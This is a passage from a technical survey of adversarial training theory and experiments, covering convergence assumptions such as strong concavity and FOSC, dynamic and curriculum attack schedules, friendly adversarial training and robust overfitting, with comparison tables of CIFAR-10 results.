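is smooth and strongly concave in r. Its worst perturbation is always r = 0, so the robust loss is 2 + cos θ. The gradient is zero at θ = 0, where the robust loss is 3, its highest value anywhere. The theorem also covers an average over the run rather than the final network, and ρ is the loss on the training images, so the theorem gives no guarantee for new ones.

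Strong concavity also makes the guarantee weaker as the network becomes more robust, as a short derivation shows. At any point x in the ball, the loss must be at least (μ/2)‖x − x\*‖² below its maximum φ. If the image has d pixel values, some corner of the ball is at least ε√d away from x\*. The loss at that corner cannot be negative, so

μ ≤ 2φ/(dε²).

For an MNIST image with ε = 0.3, dε² is about 70.6. A worst-case loss of 0.1 then requires μ to be below 0.003. With L_θx = 1 and δ = 0.01, the floor is therefore above 7. To keep the floor low, δ or L_θx would have to shrink along with the worst-case loss.

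### Strong concavity in real networks

No network made of ReLU units and linear layers satisfies the strong concavity assumption under cross-entropy, because the loss is convex on each linear piece of the network. For two different points on the same piece, strong concavity requires the loss at the midpoint to exceed the average of the two losses by at least (μ/8)‖x₁ − x₂‖², with μ > 0, but convexity implies that the midpoint loss is at most the average. Networks that also use max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, fail the assumption for the same reason, since max-pooling is piecewise linear.

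Reducing ε does not help either, because every ball contains such a pair of points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the inner problem becomes more concave as ε decreases. A smaller ball can exclude regions where a smooth loss curves upwards, but it does not change the curvature at the clean image.

ReLU units violate the smoothness assumption too, because their gradients jump. Wang and colleagues defend that assumption by citing proofs that the loss of very wide ReLU networks is "semi-smooth", but these proofs do not show that the loss is concave in the input. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) make the same two assumptions in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* and state that their assumptions exclude ReLU. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, tanh and ELU are still allowed.

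A smooth network can still have a loss that is far from concave. Logistic regression, for example, is smooth, but its loss is convex in the input. For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment is evidence against strong concavity. Their PGD runs ended far apart, but if the loss were strongly concave, every run that converged would have ended at the same point.

### Making the inner problem strongly concave

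In support of strong concavity, Wang and colleagues cite Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, who obtain it by changing the inner problem. Instead of a fixed limit on the perturbation, they subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from the clean input. With a quadratic penalty of strength γ, the attacker solves

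max over x of [ L(θ, x, y) − (γ/2)‖x − x₀‖² ].

If the loss curves upwards by at most L_xx in any direction, the penalised loss curves downwards by at least γ − L_xx. When the penalty strength γ exceeds L_xx, the problem is therefore strongly concave with μ = γ − L_xx, and gradient ascent can solve it to any accuracy. The network has to be smooth because no finite penalty can remove the upward jump in slope that a ReLU unit can cause.

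The penalised attack can miss a high loss nearby. For example, the loss 0.2 + 100r² on a single pixel has curvature 200. With γ = 300, the penalised loss is 0.2 − 50r², so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged and returns a loss of 0.2, although the highest loss in the ε-ball is 1.2 when ε = 0.1.

The penalised maximum does give an upper bound on the loss elsewhere. If φ_γ(x₀) is the penalised maximum for the clean image x₀, then every input x satisfies

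L(θ, x, y) ≤ φ_γ(x₀) + (γ/2)‖x − x₀‖².

In the one-pixel example, this limits the loss at r = 0.1 to 0.2 + 150 × 0.01 = 1.7. Averaging the inequality over the data gives a guarantee against an attacker whose changes are limited on average across the dataset, and who may therefore leave most images alone and change a few a lot. The datasets this attacker can produce form a ball in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Sinha and colleagues fix γ rather than the size of this ball, so they don't require a prescribed amount of robustness.

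The paper's abstract describes "moderate levels of robustness" for smooth losses, and the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 8/255 shows how limited this robustness can be. At that limit, the penalty on a perturbation can reach γdε²/2, or 1.51γ. Keeping the upper bound on the loss below ln 2, which guarantees correct classification everywhere in the ball, requires γ to be less than 0.46. For the inner problem to be strongly concave as well, the curvature of the loss must be below 0.46 everywhere.

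Seidman and colleagues justify assuming strong concavity by relating attacks on individual inputs to attacks on the whole dataset. Moving every input by at most ε moves the dataset by at most ε in Wasserstein distance, so an attacker with a budget for the whole dataset can do everything that an attacker confined to the ε-balls can. But strong concavity comes from the penalty, which the ε-ball problem lacks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, say they need the assumption to make the analysis tractable and that a strongly convex regulariser could justify it. They prove that training spread over many machines converges to stationary points at a rate of 1/√T, with additional errors from compressed gradients and layerwise learning rates.

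Wang and colleagues' proof could also cover the penalised problem if the attack and FOSC both used the penalised loss. A low FOSC on the original loss does not show that the penalised problem is close to solved.

### Counting attack steps

Seidman and colleagues replace the tolerance δ with an error that depends on the number of attack steps. They study You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), a training method that reduces the computation needed for the attack by reusing gradients. The attack makes m full passes through the network. After each pass, it updates the perturbation n times, recomputing only the gradient of the first layer and keeping the gradients from the later layers fixed.

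The resulting error has two parts. The first shrinks with each update and is proportional to (1 − μ/L_xx)^(mn+1), where L_xx limits how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The second comes from the outdated gradients and is proportional to (n − 1)². For a fixed number of full passes, adding updates beyond some point can therefore make the attack worse, and Seidman and colleagues' experiments support this.

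With n = 1, the attack uses no outdated gradients and is ordinary gradient ascent. The shrinking factor after ten steps is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, if μ is a tenth of L_xx, and about 0.90 if μ is a hundredth of L_xx. So even under strong concavity, a ten-step attack can be far from converged if the loss is much more curved in some directions than in others.

The proof measures the attack's progress by the size of the input gradient, and for n = 1 the bound on this gradient goes to zero as the number of steps grows. This bound can hold only if the worst perturbation lies strictly inside the ball or happens to have a zero gradient, so the analysis does not cover the usual case where the attack pushes many pixels to their limits.

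### Concave losses and losses without false peaks

Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, prove convergence under weaker conditions on the inner problem. One of them is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which for an attack means

½‖∇ₓL‖² ≥ μ · (optimality gap).

The gradient with respect to the perturbation can then be zero only at a global maximum, so the attack cannot stall at any other point. The loss does not have to be concave, and several perturbations may tie for the worst. Nouiehed and colleagues prove that the parameter gradient at any of them is still the gradient of the robust loss. This holds despite the ties because the condition must hold for every θ. If two separate peaks tied but had different parameter gradients, a small change in θ would make one lower than the other, and the lower peak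 would violate the condition by being a stationary point that is not a global maximum.

Under this condition, the number of attack steps per update needs to grow only logarithmically with the desired accuracy. However, the theorem applies to unbounded perturbations, so it does not cover attacks restricted to an ε-ball. Deep networks may also violate the condition, which fails if there is any local maximum or flat region below the global maximum.

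Nouiehed and colleagues also treat inner problems that are concave but not strongly concave, and in this case they allow constraints on the attacker. They add a small quadratic penalty to make the problem strongly concave. Sinha and colleagues' penalty has to outweigh the upward curvature of the loss, but a concave loss has none, so any positive strength is enough. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a penalty of strength 0.01 changes the maximum loss in the ball by at most 0.015. Training is slower under this weaker condition, and halving the remaining error takes about 11 times as many gradient evaluations, compared with about four times under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition (ignoring logarithmic factors).

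In both cases, the algorithm finds an approximate first-order Nash equilibrium, where, to first order, neither side can improve much by a move of length at most 1. The attacker's part of this condition is FOSC with a limit on the length of the move. As with Wang and colleagues' theorem, the robust loss at such a point may still be high. Nouiehed and colleagues tested their algorithm on fair classification rather than adversarial examples.

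### Very wide networks and arbitrary attacks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, treat the attack as a function that takes the current network and an image and returns an allowed perturbation, with no assumption about how well the attack works. They require the network to be extremely wide, so that its output is almost linear in its parameters near their random starting values. For a fixed perturbed image, the loss is then almost convex in the parameters.

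The main idea of the proof is to compare the current network with the most robust network near the starting point.

1. Let W\* be the network with the lowest robust loss in this neighbourhood, and let ρ\* be that loss.
2. At each update, the attack perturbs the images for the current network. W\* has an average loss of at most ρ\* on these images, because ρ\* already covers every allowed perturbation.
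3. If the current network has a clearly higher loss on them, near-convexity ensures that a small gradient step moves its parameters closer to W\*.
4. The distance to W\* cannot keep shrinking forever, so at some update the loss on the attack's examples must come within a chosen error τ of ρ\*.

This argument works for ReLU networks and for cross-entropy, and it doesn't require a unique worst perturbation or a differentiable robust loss. But the theorem adds a projection step that keeps the parameters near their starting values.

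Unlike a guarantee of stationarity, this result can ensure a low loss, but only on examples from the attack used in training. If that attack always returned the clean image, the theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee a low loss only on clean images. For a network trained against PGD, the guarantee covers only the same PGD attack, and a stronger attack may still find examples with a high loss. Gao and colleagues list extending the result to other attacks as an open problem.

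The required width is also far larger than that of any real network. It grows at least as fast as H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of trained layers. With ten layers and τ = 0.1, this is 10²³, ignoring constant factors.

The guarantee is useful only if ρ\* is low. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, Gao and colleagues prove that a robust network exists near the starting point if the corresponding infinitely wide model can fit every allowed perturbation of the training images. In general, the required width grows exponentially with the input dimension.

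They also prove that robustness requires more capacity. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A class needs a VC dimension of at least order nd to fit any n well-separated points in d dimensions together with the balls around them, whereas order n log n is enough to fit the points alone. For the CIFAR-10 training set, ignoring constants, these values are about 154 million and less than a million. This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks reach a lower loss on adversarial examples.

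### Linear models with an exact attack

For a linear classifier, the attack can find the exact worst perturbation in one step. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use this case to study adversarial training without any inner error. With weights w and a label y of 1 or −1, the worst-case logistic loss of one example is

ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x₀⟩ + ε‖w‖₁)).

The loss is convex in the input, so Wang and colleagues' theorem does not apply, even though the inner maximisation is solved exactly. The robust loss is also not smooth in the weights, because the term ε‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever a weight is zero. The kink arises because changing the input coordinate that this weight multiplies has no effect, so all allowed changes to it are equally bad.

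Feng and Paudice assume that some linear classifier separates the two classes even after every allowed perturbation. Under this assumption, they prove that gradient descent with any constant learning rate turns the weights towards the direction with the largest robust margin, which keeps the perturbed training points as far as possible from the decision boundary. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues (2020) required a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

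The direction of the weights converges very slowly. After t steps, its distance from the best direction is of the order of ln ln t / ln t, and Feng and Paudice give a two-point dataset on which convergence is no faster. The value of ln ln t / ln t is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

On any one dataset of this kind, the robust loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the constant depends on the data. Feng and Paudice prove that no rate holds for all datasets. For any ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε, whatever the learning rate. If training continues, the loss rises again infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression on separable data it eventually falls at every step.

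The dataset contains a single example, with one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ others equal to 1/(4T²). The attacker can reverse the sign of every small coordinate, so the best weight for each is zero. But gradient descent keeps overshooting zero, and the terms ε|wⱼ| add up across these coordinates. With ε = 1 and T = 100, the example has 1.6 billion coordinates, so this is a worst case. Still, it shows that an exact attack does not ensure fast or steady progress.

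Feng and Paudice also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, while training several kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with learning rate η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays near it. In adversarial training, it rose at first and then tended to fall. Feng and Paudice held the adversarial examples fixed when they computed sharpness, so their measurement reflects only L_θθ and leaves out L_θxL_xθ/μ, the part of L_ρ that comes from the movement of the worst perturbation. The fall in sharpness therefore does not show that η meets the condition in Wang and colleagues' theorem, which is that η is at most 1/L_ρ.

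The table compares the conditions and conclusions of these analyses.

| Analysis | Main assumption | Accuracy the attack needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Smooth loss, strongly concave in the input | FOSC at most δ | Robust training loss nearly stationary on average, with a floor of 2L_θx²δ/μ |
| Sinha and colleagues | Smooth loss, penalty stronger than its curvature | Near-exact solution of the penalised problem | Upper bound on the average loss for a limited total change to the data |
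| Seidman and colleagues | Smooth loss, strongly concave in the input | Error set by the number of attack steps | Robust training loss nearly stationary on average, with a floor set by the attack error |
| Nouiehed and colleagues, Polyak-Łojasiewicz case | Zero gradient only at global maxima, no limit on the perturbation | Steps grow with the logarithm of the accuracy | Approximate first-order equilibrium |
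| Nouiehed and colleagues, concave case | Smooth loss, concave in the input | Approximate solution with a small penalty | Approximate first-order equilibrium, reached more slowly |
| Gao and colleagues | Extremely wide network | None | Loss on the training attack's examples close to the best robust loss near the starting point |
| Feng and Paudice | Linear model, classes separable after perturbation | Exact | Direction with the largest robust margin, but no rate for the loss that holds for all datasets |

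## Experiments on convergence quality and robustness

The convergence theorem describes what follows, under strong assumptions, if every attack reaches a given FOSC. Experiments are needed to test whether a lower FOSC goes with a more robust network in practice. Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Their usual attack was PGD with a random start and ten steps of size ε/4.

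### FOSC and the success of an attack

After training the network with this attack, they ran the same attack on the test images and sorted the resulting adversarial examples by FOSC into 20 groups covering the range from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher average loss and lower accuracy, and both relationships were almost linear.

The direction of this trend supports FOSC. Cross-entropy has a larger gradient at misclassified points than at confidently classified ones, so if FOSC reflected only gradient size, examples with a higher loss would tend to have a higher FOSC. On this network, the examples' position in the ε-ball evidently mattered more than gradient size. A more confident network could behave differently, because many of its correctly classified images would have tiny gradients, and so a FOSC near zero despite a low loss.

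However, the groups contain different images under one attack, not the same image under stronger and weaker attacks. An image may have a low FOSC after ten steps simply because its gradient keeps the same signs across the whole ball, which makes the image easy to attack. The 20 examples that Wang and colleagues followed step by step are better evidence, because FOSC fell steadily towards zero and the loss rose as the attack went on. The groups also cover a narrow range and probably leave out most images, since fewer than 30% of the adversarial examples had a FOSC of 0.1 or less late in a similar training run.

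### Step size and number of steps

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether FOSC during training predicts the robustness of the finished network. They trained several networks with 20-step attacks, varying only the step size, from ε down to ε/8. They then tested every network against PGD with each of these step sizes. Training with steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the best results against all the test attacks. In the last epoch, the adversarial examples of these networks also had FOSC values more concentrated near zero. The loss distributions were almost the same for all the networks.

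Next they fixed the step size at ε/6 and varied the number of steps from 10 to 40. Robustness and the distributions of FOSC and the loss hardly changed. Twelve steps of ε/6 are enough to cross the ball from one face to the opposite one, so more steps help only if the gradient changes sign on the way.

Wang and colleagues conclude that FOSC indicates final robustness more reliably than the loss does. The loss is unsurprisingly a poor indicator, because training lowers it on whatever examples its own attack finds. The evidence for FOSC is weaker than this conclusion suggests. It comes from a handful of networks with one architecture on one dataset, and in one of the two comparisons the networks hardly differed in robustness, so there was little for FOSC to predict.

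### Low FOSC in the early epochs

Wang and colleagues measured FOSC at epochs 10, 60 and 100 of a 120-epoch run, using ten-step attacks with step sizes of ε/4 and ε/8. For both attacks, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, whose distributions overlapped. They infer that PGD easily finds well-converged examples early in training, and they suspect that the network overfits to these strong examples.

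Small gradients are another possible explanation, though this is a conjecture. FOSC can never exceed 2ε‖g‖₁, its value when every pixel is at the wrong end of its range. With ε = 8/255 and a gradient norm of 1.5, this limit is 0.094, so every point in the ball would have a FOSC below 0.1. Even the clean image would have a FOSC of only 0.047. A network early in training gives similar probabilities for every input, so its gradients may well be this small.

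The run with steps of ε/8 offers a partial check. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most 1.25ε, but a pixel with a random start may be up to 2ε from its limit. Even if the gradient never changed, three pixels in eight would stop short of their limit, and FOSC would be about 14% of its value at the clean image. So for this attack, FOSC can be very close to zero only if the gradient is small.

*Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) provides some independent support. Its plots of the loss around an input at epochs 1 and 10 show the loss getting steeper during training. FOSC grows in proportion to this steepness even if the attack converges equally well throughout. Both explanations could be partly right, because a loss that is almost flat may also be almost linear, which would make the corner easy for PGD to reach. Measuring ε‖g‖₁ at the same three epochs would help to tell the explanations apart.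 If the early attacks converged better, FOSC would be lower early on as a fraction of ε‖g‖₁ as well as in absolute terms.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD for the remaining 100. It was more robust than a network trained with PGD throughout. Late in training, over 35% of its adversarial examples had a FOSC of 0.1 or less, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout. Strong attacks in the first 20 epochs were therefore unnecessary for this network and may have been harmful.

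FGSM examples reach a lower loss than PGD examples, but FGSM still moves almost every pixel by the full ε, so the network trains on large perturbations from the first epoch. The switch to PGD also came 40 epochs before the first cut in the learning rate, which left the network ample time to adapt. A longer FGSM phase would risk catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

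### Dynamic training

Wang and colleagues used these observations to design a training method called dynamic adversarial training. It tightens a limit on FOSC in every epoch, instead of switching once from a weak attack to a strong one. On CIFAR-10, a round of training goes as follows.

1. Set the threshold for epoch t to 0.5 × (1 − t/100), or to zero from epoch 100 onwards.
2. Start every image in the batch at a random point in its ε-ball and take one PGD step of ε/4.
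3. Compute FOSC for every image, and stop the attack on those where it is below the threshold.
4. Continue with the other images until they too are below the threshold or have taken ten steps.
5. Update the parameters on the resulting examples.

At epoch 50 the threshold is 0.25. In the last 20 epochs it is zero, so almost no image stops early and the method becomes ordinary ten-step PGD training. For MNIST the threshold also starts at 0.5, although ε is almost ten times larger there, and reaches zero at epoch 40 of 50.

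The printed pseudocode is inconsistent about when the attack should stop perturbing an image. The attack continues only on images whose indicator is 1. The formula sets the indicator to 1 when FOSC is at or below the threshold, but according to the comment beside it, the indicator becomes 0 there. Under the formula, the attack would stop perturbing badly converged images and continue perturbing well-converged ones. In the last 20 epochs, it would continue only on images whose FOSC was exactly zero, so nearly all images would receive a single step. The paper's text agrees with the comment, and Umrajkar's later version of the algorithm also stops once FOSC falls below the threshold.

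The table compares dynamic training with standard PGD training. The larger network is a WideResNet, ten times wider than an ordinary residual network. The C&W attack is named after Carlini and Wagner. Here it uses 30 PGD steps to raise the score of a wrong class relative to the correct one, rather than to raise the cross-entropy.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
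| Eight layers, standard | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, standard | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

On the WideResNet, the gain is 7.4 percentage points under FGSM and 2.9 under PGD, but only 0.5 under C&W. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point, so the C&W gain could be due to chance. The standard figures for this network also come from Mądry and colleagues' published results, so the comparison is between separate training efforts. On MNIST, dynamic training gained less than one point under PGD and C&W. On CIFAR-10, the advantage shrank when Wang and colleagues reduced ε to 2/255 for both training and testing.

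The reported gains are larger against black-box attacks, where the attacker builds the adversarial examples on a different network. Against 20-step PGD transferred from a ResNet-50, the small network kept 72.02% accuracy with dynamic training and 65.60% with standard training. These figures are almost the same as the clean accuracies of 72.17% and 66.31%, so the transferred attack barely worked on either network, and the difference between them mostly reflects their accuracy on clean images. Under the transferred C&W attack, accuracy with dynamic training was 72.85%, which is higher than on clean images.

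Dynamic training, which produced the more robust network, also had lower FOSC at the end of training. At epoch 100, over 40% of its adversarial examples had a FOSC of 0.1 or less, compared with under 30% in standard training. Both methods used the same ten-step attack by then, so the difference must come from the networks. Dynamic training may have produced a loss that is easier to maximise, or one with smaller gradients.

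### Weak early attacks in the convergence theorem

The convergence theorem cannot explain these gains. In its bound, a weak attack only adds to the error that remains however long training lasts. The added error is proportional to the average tolerance, which is about 0.21 for the CIFAR-10 schedule. Lowering the tolerance to zero by epoch 50 instead of 100 would halve this average, and starting at zero would make it zero. The bound is therefore tightest for an attack that converges from the first epoch, but that kind of attack did worse in the experiments.

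The two results are consistent because the theorem bounds the gradient of the robust loss on the training images, while the experiments measure accuracy on test images. A network can end further from a stationary point and still generalise better. Where its assumptions hold, the theorem does limit the damage from weak early examples. This damage matters less in longer runs. If the threshold still reached zero at epoch 100 but training lasted 1,000 epochs, the average tolerance would be only 0.025.

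Even this use of the bound requires the attack to reach the threshold, which it often did not do late in training. At epoch 100 the threshold was zero, but more than half of the examples probably still had a FOSC above 0.1 after ten steps. The average threshold is therefore not a safe value for δ.

Wang and colleagues suggest that hard examples early in training may hinder the network from learning features, or push it towards overly complex ones too soon. They leave open how the early and late stages of training interact.

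### Schedules based on the number of steps

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) started with weak attacks before FOSC was introduced, and measured difficulty by the number of PGD steps. Training begins with a lesson on clean images. Lesson k then uses PGD with k steps of size ε/k, up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. The next lesson begins once accuracy on held-out images, measured against all the attacks so far, has not improved for ten epochs.

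With two additions to the curriculum, the best CIFAR-10 network reached 69.27% accuracy, compared with 46.18% for standard adversarial training. An image counted as correct only if every attack in a set failed on it, including PGD with up to 100 steps. The curriculum alone did not produce this gain. On a ResNet-50, it lowered accuracy from 45.39% to 41.09%. The first addition, mixing examples from all earlier lessons into each batch to stop the network from forgetting them, lowered accuracy further to 2.85%. Adding the second, rounding every pixel value to one of 16 levels, raised it to 65.93%.

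The 2.85% shows how narrowly a network can adapt to its training attack. The same network kept 73.36% accuracy against PGD with at most seven steps. These attacks always start at the clean image and use fixed step sizes, so the network could learn to resist the particular points they reach.

Rounding makes the high figures hard to trust. Each rounding level is about 16/255 wide, twice the usual ε, so rounding removes many perturbations. Its gradient is also zero almost everywhere, which can hide adversarial examples from gradient attacks. Cai and colleagues themselves note that earlier work easily broke rounding when it was the only defence.

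Wang and colleagues found no clear gain in robustness from the curriculum over standard training. On the small network, the curriculum gave 40.12% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 35.77% under C&W, compared with 40.02% and 36.33% for standard training. On the WideResNet, it gave 46.06% and 42.28%, with clean accuracy ten points lower than standard training. They argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty because extra steps can overshoot a maximum. When they measured FOSC during curriculum training, examples from attacks with the same number of steps had widely different values.

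### Annealing the attack to save time

*Amata* changes the step size along with the number of steps. For CIFAR-10, training starts with two attack steps of 10/255 and ends with ten steps of 2/255, so the total distance a pixel can travel stays at 20/255. The number of steps rises linearly and averages six. Ye and colleagues mainly aim to save time rather than gain robustness.

They justify the schedule with optimal control theory, which looks for the best way to steer a process over time, here the loss under attack plus a cost for each attack step. For a network with one parameter θ and an input x without limits, they take the loss

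L(θ, x) = θ²/2 − (x − θ)²/(θ² + 1).

The worst input is x = θ, so the robust loss is θ²/2, and training moves θ towards zero. As θ approaches zero, the curvature of the loss in x, which is 2/(θ² + 1), rises to 2. The peak becomes narrower, so the attack's optimal step size, (θ² + 1)/2, falls. If θ starts at 3, the step size falls from 5 to 0.5, and the attack needs ten times as many steps to cover the same total distance.

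In this example, a plain gradient step of the optimal size lands exactly on the peak for any value of θ, so the early attack is as accurate as the late one. The example supports taking large steps while the loss is smooth and broad, but it gives no reason to expect a benefit from poorly converged adversarial examples. Ye and colleagues' convergence theorem uses the same main assumptions as Wang and colleagues' theorem, and both include an error term that more training does not reduce.

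On MNIST, increasing the number of attack steps from 5 to 40 over the course of training gave a robustness of 91.47%. Using 40 steps throughout gave 90.56% and took about 56% longer, while using 10 steps throughout gave only 68.07%. A weak attack evidently does no harm early in training, but it does if used throughout.

### Stopping soon after misclassification

Friendly adversarial training, by contrast, avoids the worst perturbation even at the end of training. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) look for the lowest-loss perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image by some margin. In practice, they stop PGD when the network misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. If it never does, PGD uses all its steps. The attack becomes stronger without a preset schedule because a more robust network takes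 more steps to fool.

The argument for stopping the attack early is that an example with the highest loss may lie deep among the images of another class. In the internal layers of a small network, examples from two CIFAR-10 classes overlapped heavily after a full PGD attack, but not after the shortened one. Allowing more steps after the first misclassification steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy stopped improving after about two extra steps.

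Friendly examples can be far from converged. If PGD starts at the clean image and stops after two steps of ε/10, no pixel moves by more than 0.2ε. FOSC is then at least 80% of the value that the same gradient would give at the clean image. If robustness depended on well-converged examples late in training, training on friendly examples should work badly.

On a WideResNet trained with ε = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' method was about as robust as standard adversarial training, with 46.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 46.82% under C&W. Its clean accuracy was 89.34%, two points higher than that of the standard method. Dynamic training was more robust, at 48.70% and 47.27%. Zhang and colleagues exceeded those figures, with 49.86% and 48.65%, only by doubling ε to 16/255 during training. They did not train the dynamic method with the larger ε, so the comparison does not show which stopping rule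 is better.

A different training loss had a larger effect than either rule. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs on the perturbed and clean images. On a similar WideResNet, it reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 54.47% under C&W. Adding the friendly stopping rule at ε = 8/255 lowered these to 55.98% and 54.29% and raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several of these methods on the same hardware. Times are for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10.

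| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 1.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 6.4 |
| Dynamic (FOSC) | 85.29% | 47.75% | 47.70% | 7.3 |
| Annealed (Amata) | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 4.0 |
| Friendly | 89.30% | 41.34% | 41.16% | 4.1 |

Dynamic training does slightly better than ten-step PGD training under the PGD attack, but four points worse under C&W. If each network is judged by the lower of its two accuracies, ten-step PGD, dynamic and annealed training all score between 47.3% and 47.7%, a difference within sampling error, and only their training times differ clearly. Friendly training does much worse here than in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. Ye and colleagues suspect this is because examples near the decision boundary have too low a loss to be useful.

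Although dynamic training stops many attacks early, it took 13% longer than ten-step PGD. A likely reason is that the algorithm keeps computing gradients for the whole batch until the attack on every image has stopped.

The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concludes that curriculum methods improve accuracy on clean images while preserving robustness. Zhang and colleagues' results for friendly training are consistent with this, as are the results for dynamic training on the small network. On the WideResNet, however, both dynamic training and Cai and colleagues' curriculum lowered clean accuracy.

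### A FOSC schedule for a vision-language model

*DAC-LoRA* applies the dynamic threshold to CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. Umrajkar keeps CLIP's weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The main experiments use four training images per class. The threshold starts at 0.1, a fifth of Wang and colleagues' value, and falls to zero. The training loss also has a term that keeps the internal representations of the clean and perturbed images similar.

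The table gives results for ViT-B/16, one of the two CLIP versions tested. "Attacked" means accuracy under 20-step PGD, the only attack used.

| Dataset | Fixed PGD, clean | Fixed PGD, attacked | FOSC schedule, clean | FOSC schedule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 82.60% | 61.01% | 94.20% | 72.86% |
| DTD (textures) | 37.59% | 19.50% | 55.20% | 31.44% |
| Oxford Pets | 4.80% | 3.24% | 81.98% | 44.45% |
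| UCF101 (actions) | 1.14% | 1.14% | 71.85% | 37.75% |

The largest gains come from runs in which training with fixed PGD collapsed. UCF101 has 101 classes, so 1.14% accuracy is close to guessing. These failures suggest that a gradual start can stabilise the fine-tuning of a pretrained model, but a lower learning rate or a smaller ε may also have been enough to fix the baseline. On the two datasets where fixed PGD worked, the schedule still raised accuracy under attack by about 12 points.

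The strength of the test attack is unclear. The description of the experiment gives its ε as 8/255, but a second table lists the same scores under 2/255. In that table, networks trained and tested at 8/255 score lower: 65.27% on Caltech101, 22.93% on DTD, 27.45% on Oxford Pets and 26.38% on UCF101. The headline results therefore probably come from the weaker attack, at 2/255. The tests also omitted AutoAttack and all gradient-free attacks, so the results could overstate robustness at either ε.

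### Robust overfitting

All these schedules try to improve the training examples, but a network can fit such examples ever more closely while becoming less robust on new images, an effect called robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that it caused large losses of robustness on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm. In ordinary training, by contrast, very large networks can usually train for as long as possible without much harm to test accuracy.

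Cai and colleagues had recorded the pattern two years earlier. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, its accuracy under attack peaked at around 45% on test images and then fell, but kept rising on training images.

Overfitting to the attack is a separate problem from robust overfitting. On SVHN, one of Cai and colleagues' networks reached 88% accuracy under the ten-step PGD it had trained against, but only 9% under 50 steps and 5% under 100. A better attack during training could expose this weakness, but it would not prevent robust overfitting, because even an exact solution of the inner maximisation concerns only the training images.

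The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues tried several classical and modern alternatives, including regularisation and data augmentation, and none alone did significantly better than this early stopping.

Their finding makes training schedules harder to compare, because an advantage at the end of training can largely disappear when each network is tested at its best checkpoint, as it did in Robey and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues appear to compare networks at the end of training, after two cuts in the learning rate. Dynamic training spends fewer epochs on strong attacks, so it may have overfitted less by epoch 120 without ever producing a more robust network than the best checkpoint of standard training. Comparing the best checkpoints of both methods would show whether this happened.

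Overfitting need not destroy robustness in principle. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that large networks can have an arbitrarily small error on adversarial training examples and still have a low robust error on new data. The proof requires well-separated classes, good-quality data and a suitable limit on the perturbation. It constructs the networks directly, so it does not show that gradient descent would find them. Shi and colleagues also conclude that some gap between robust performance on training and test data is inevitable.

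### Inner attacks in recent work

Recent experiments still often use the attack from 2019. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, train all their networks with ten PGD steps of ε/4 to match earlier work. Among the other methods they describe, LAS-AT adjusts the attack's strength for each image, and CFA adjusts it for each class. Their own method, A3, keeps the attack unchanged and adds a small module that rescales the signals inside the network.

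Results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show why robustness gains measured with 20-step PGD need a second test. CAS and CIFS are older modules that suppress unreliable channels in the network.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
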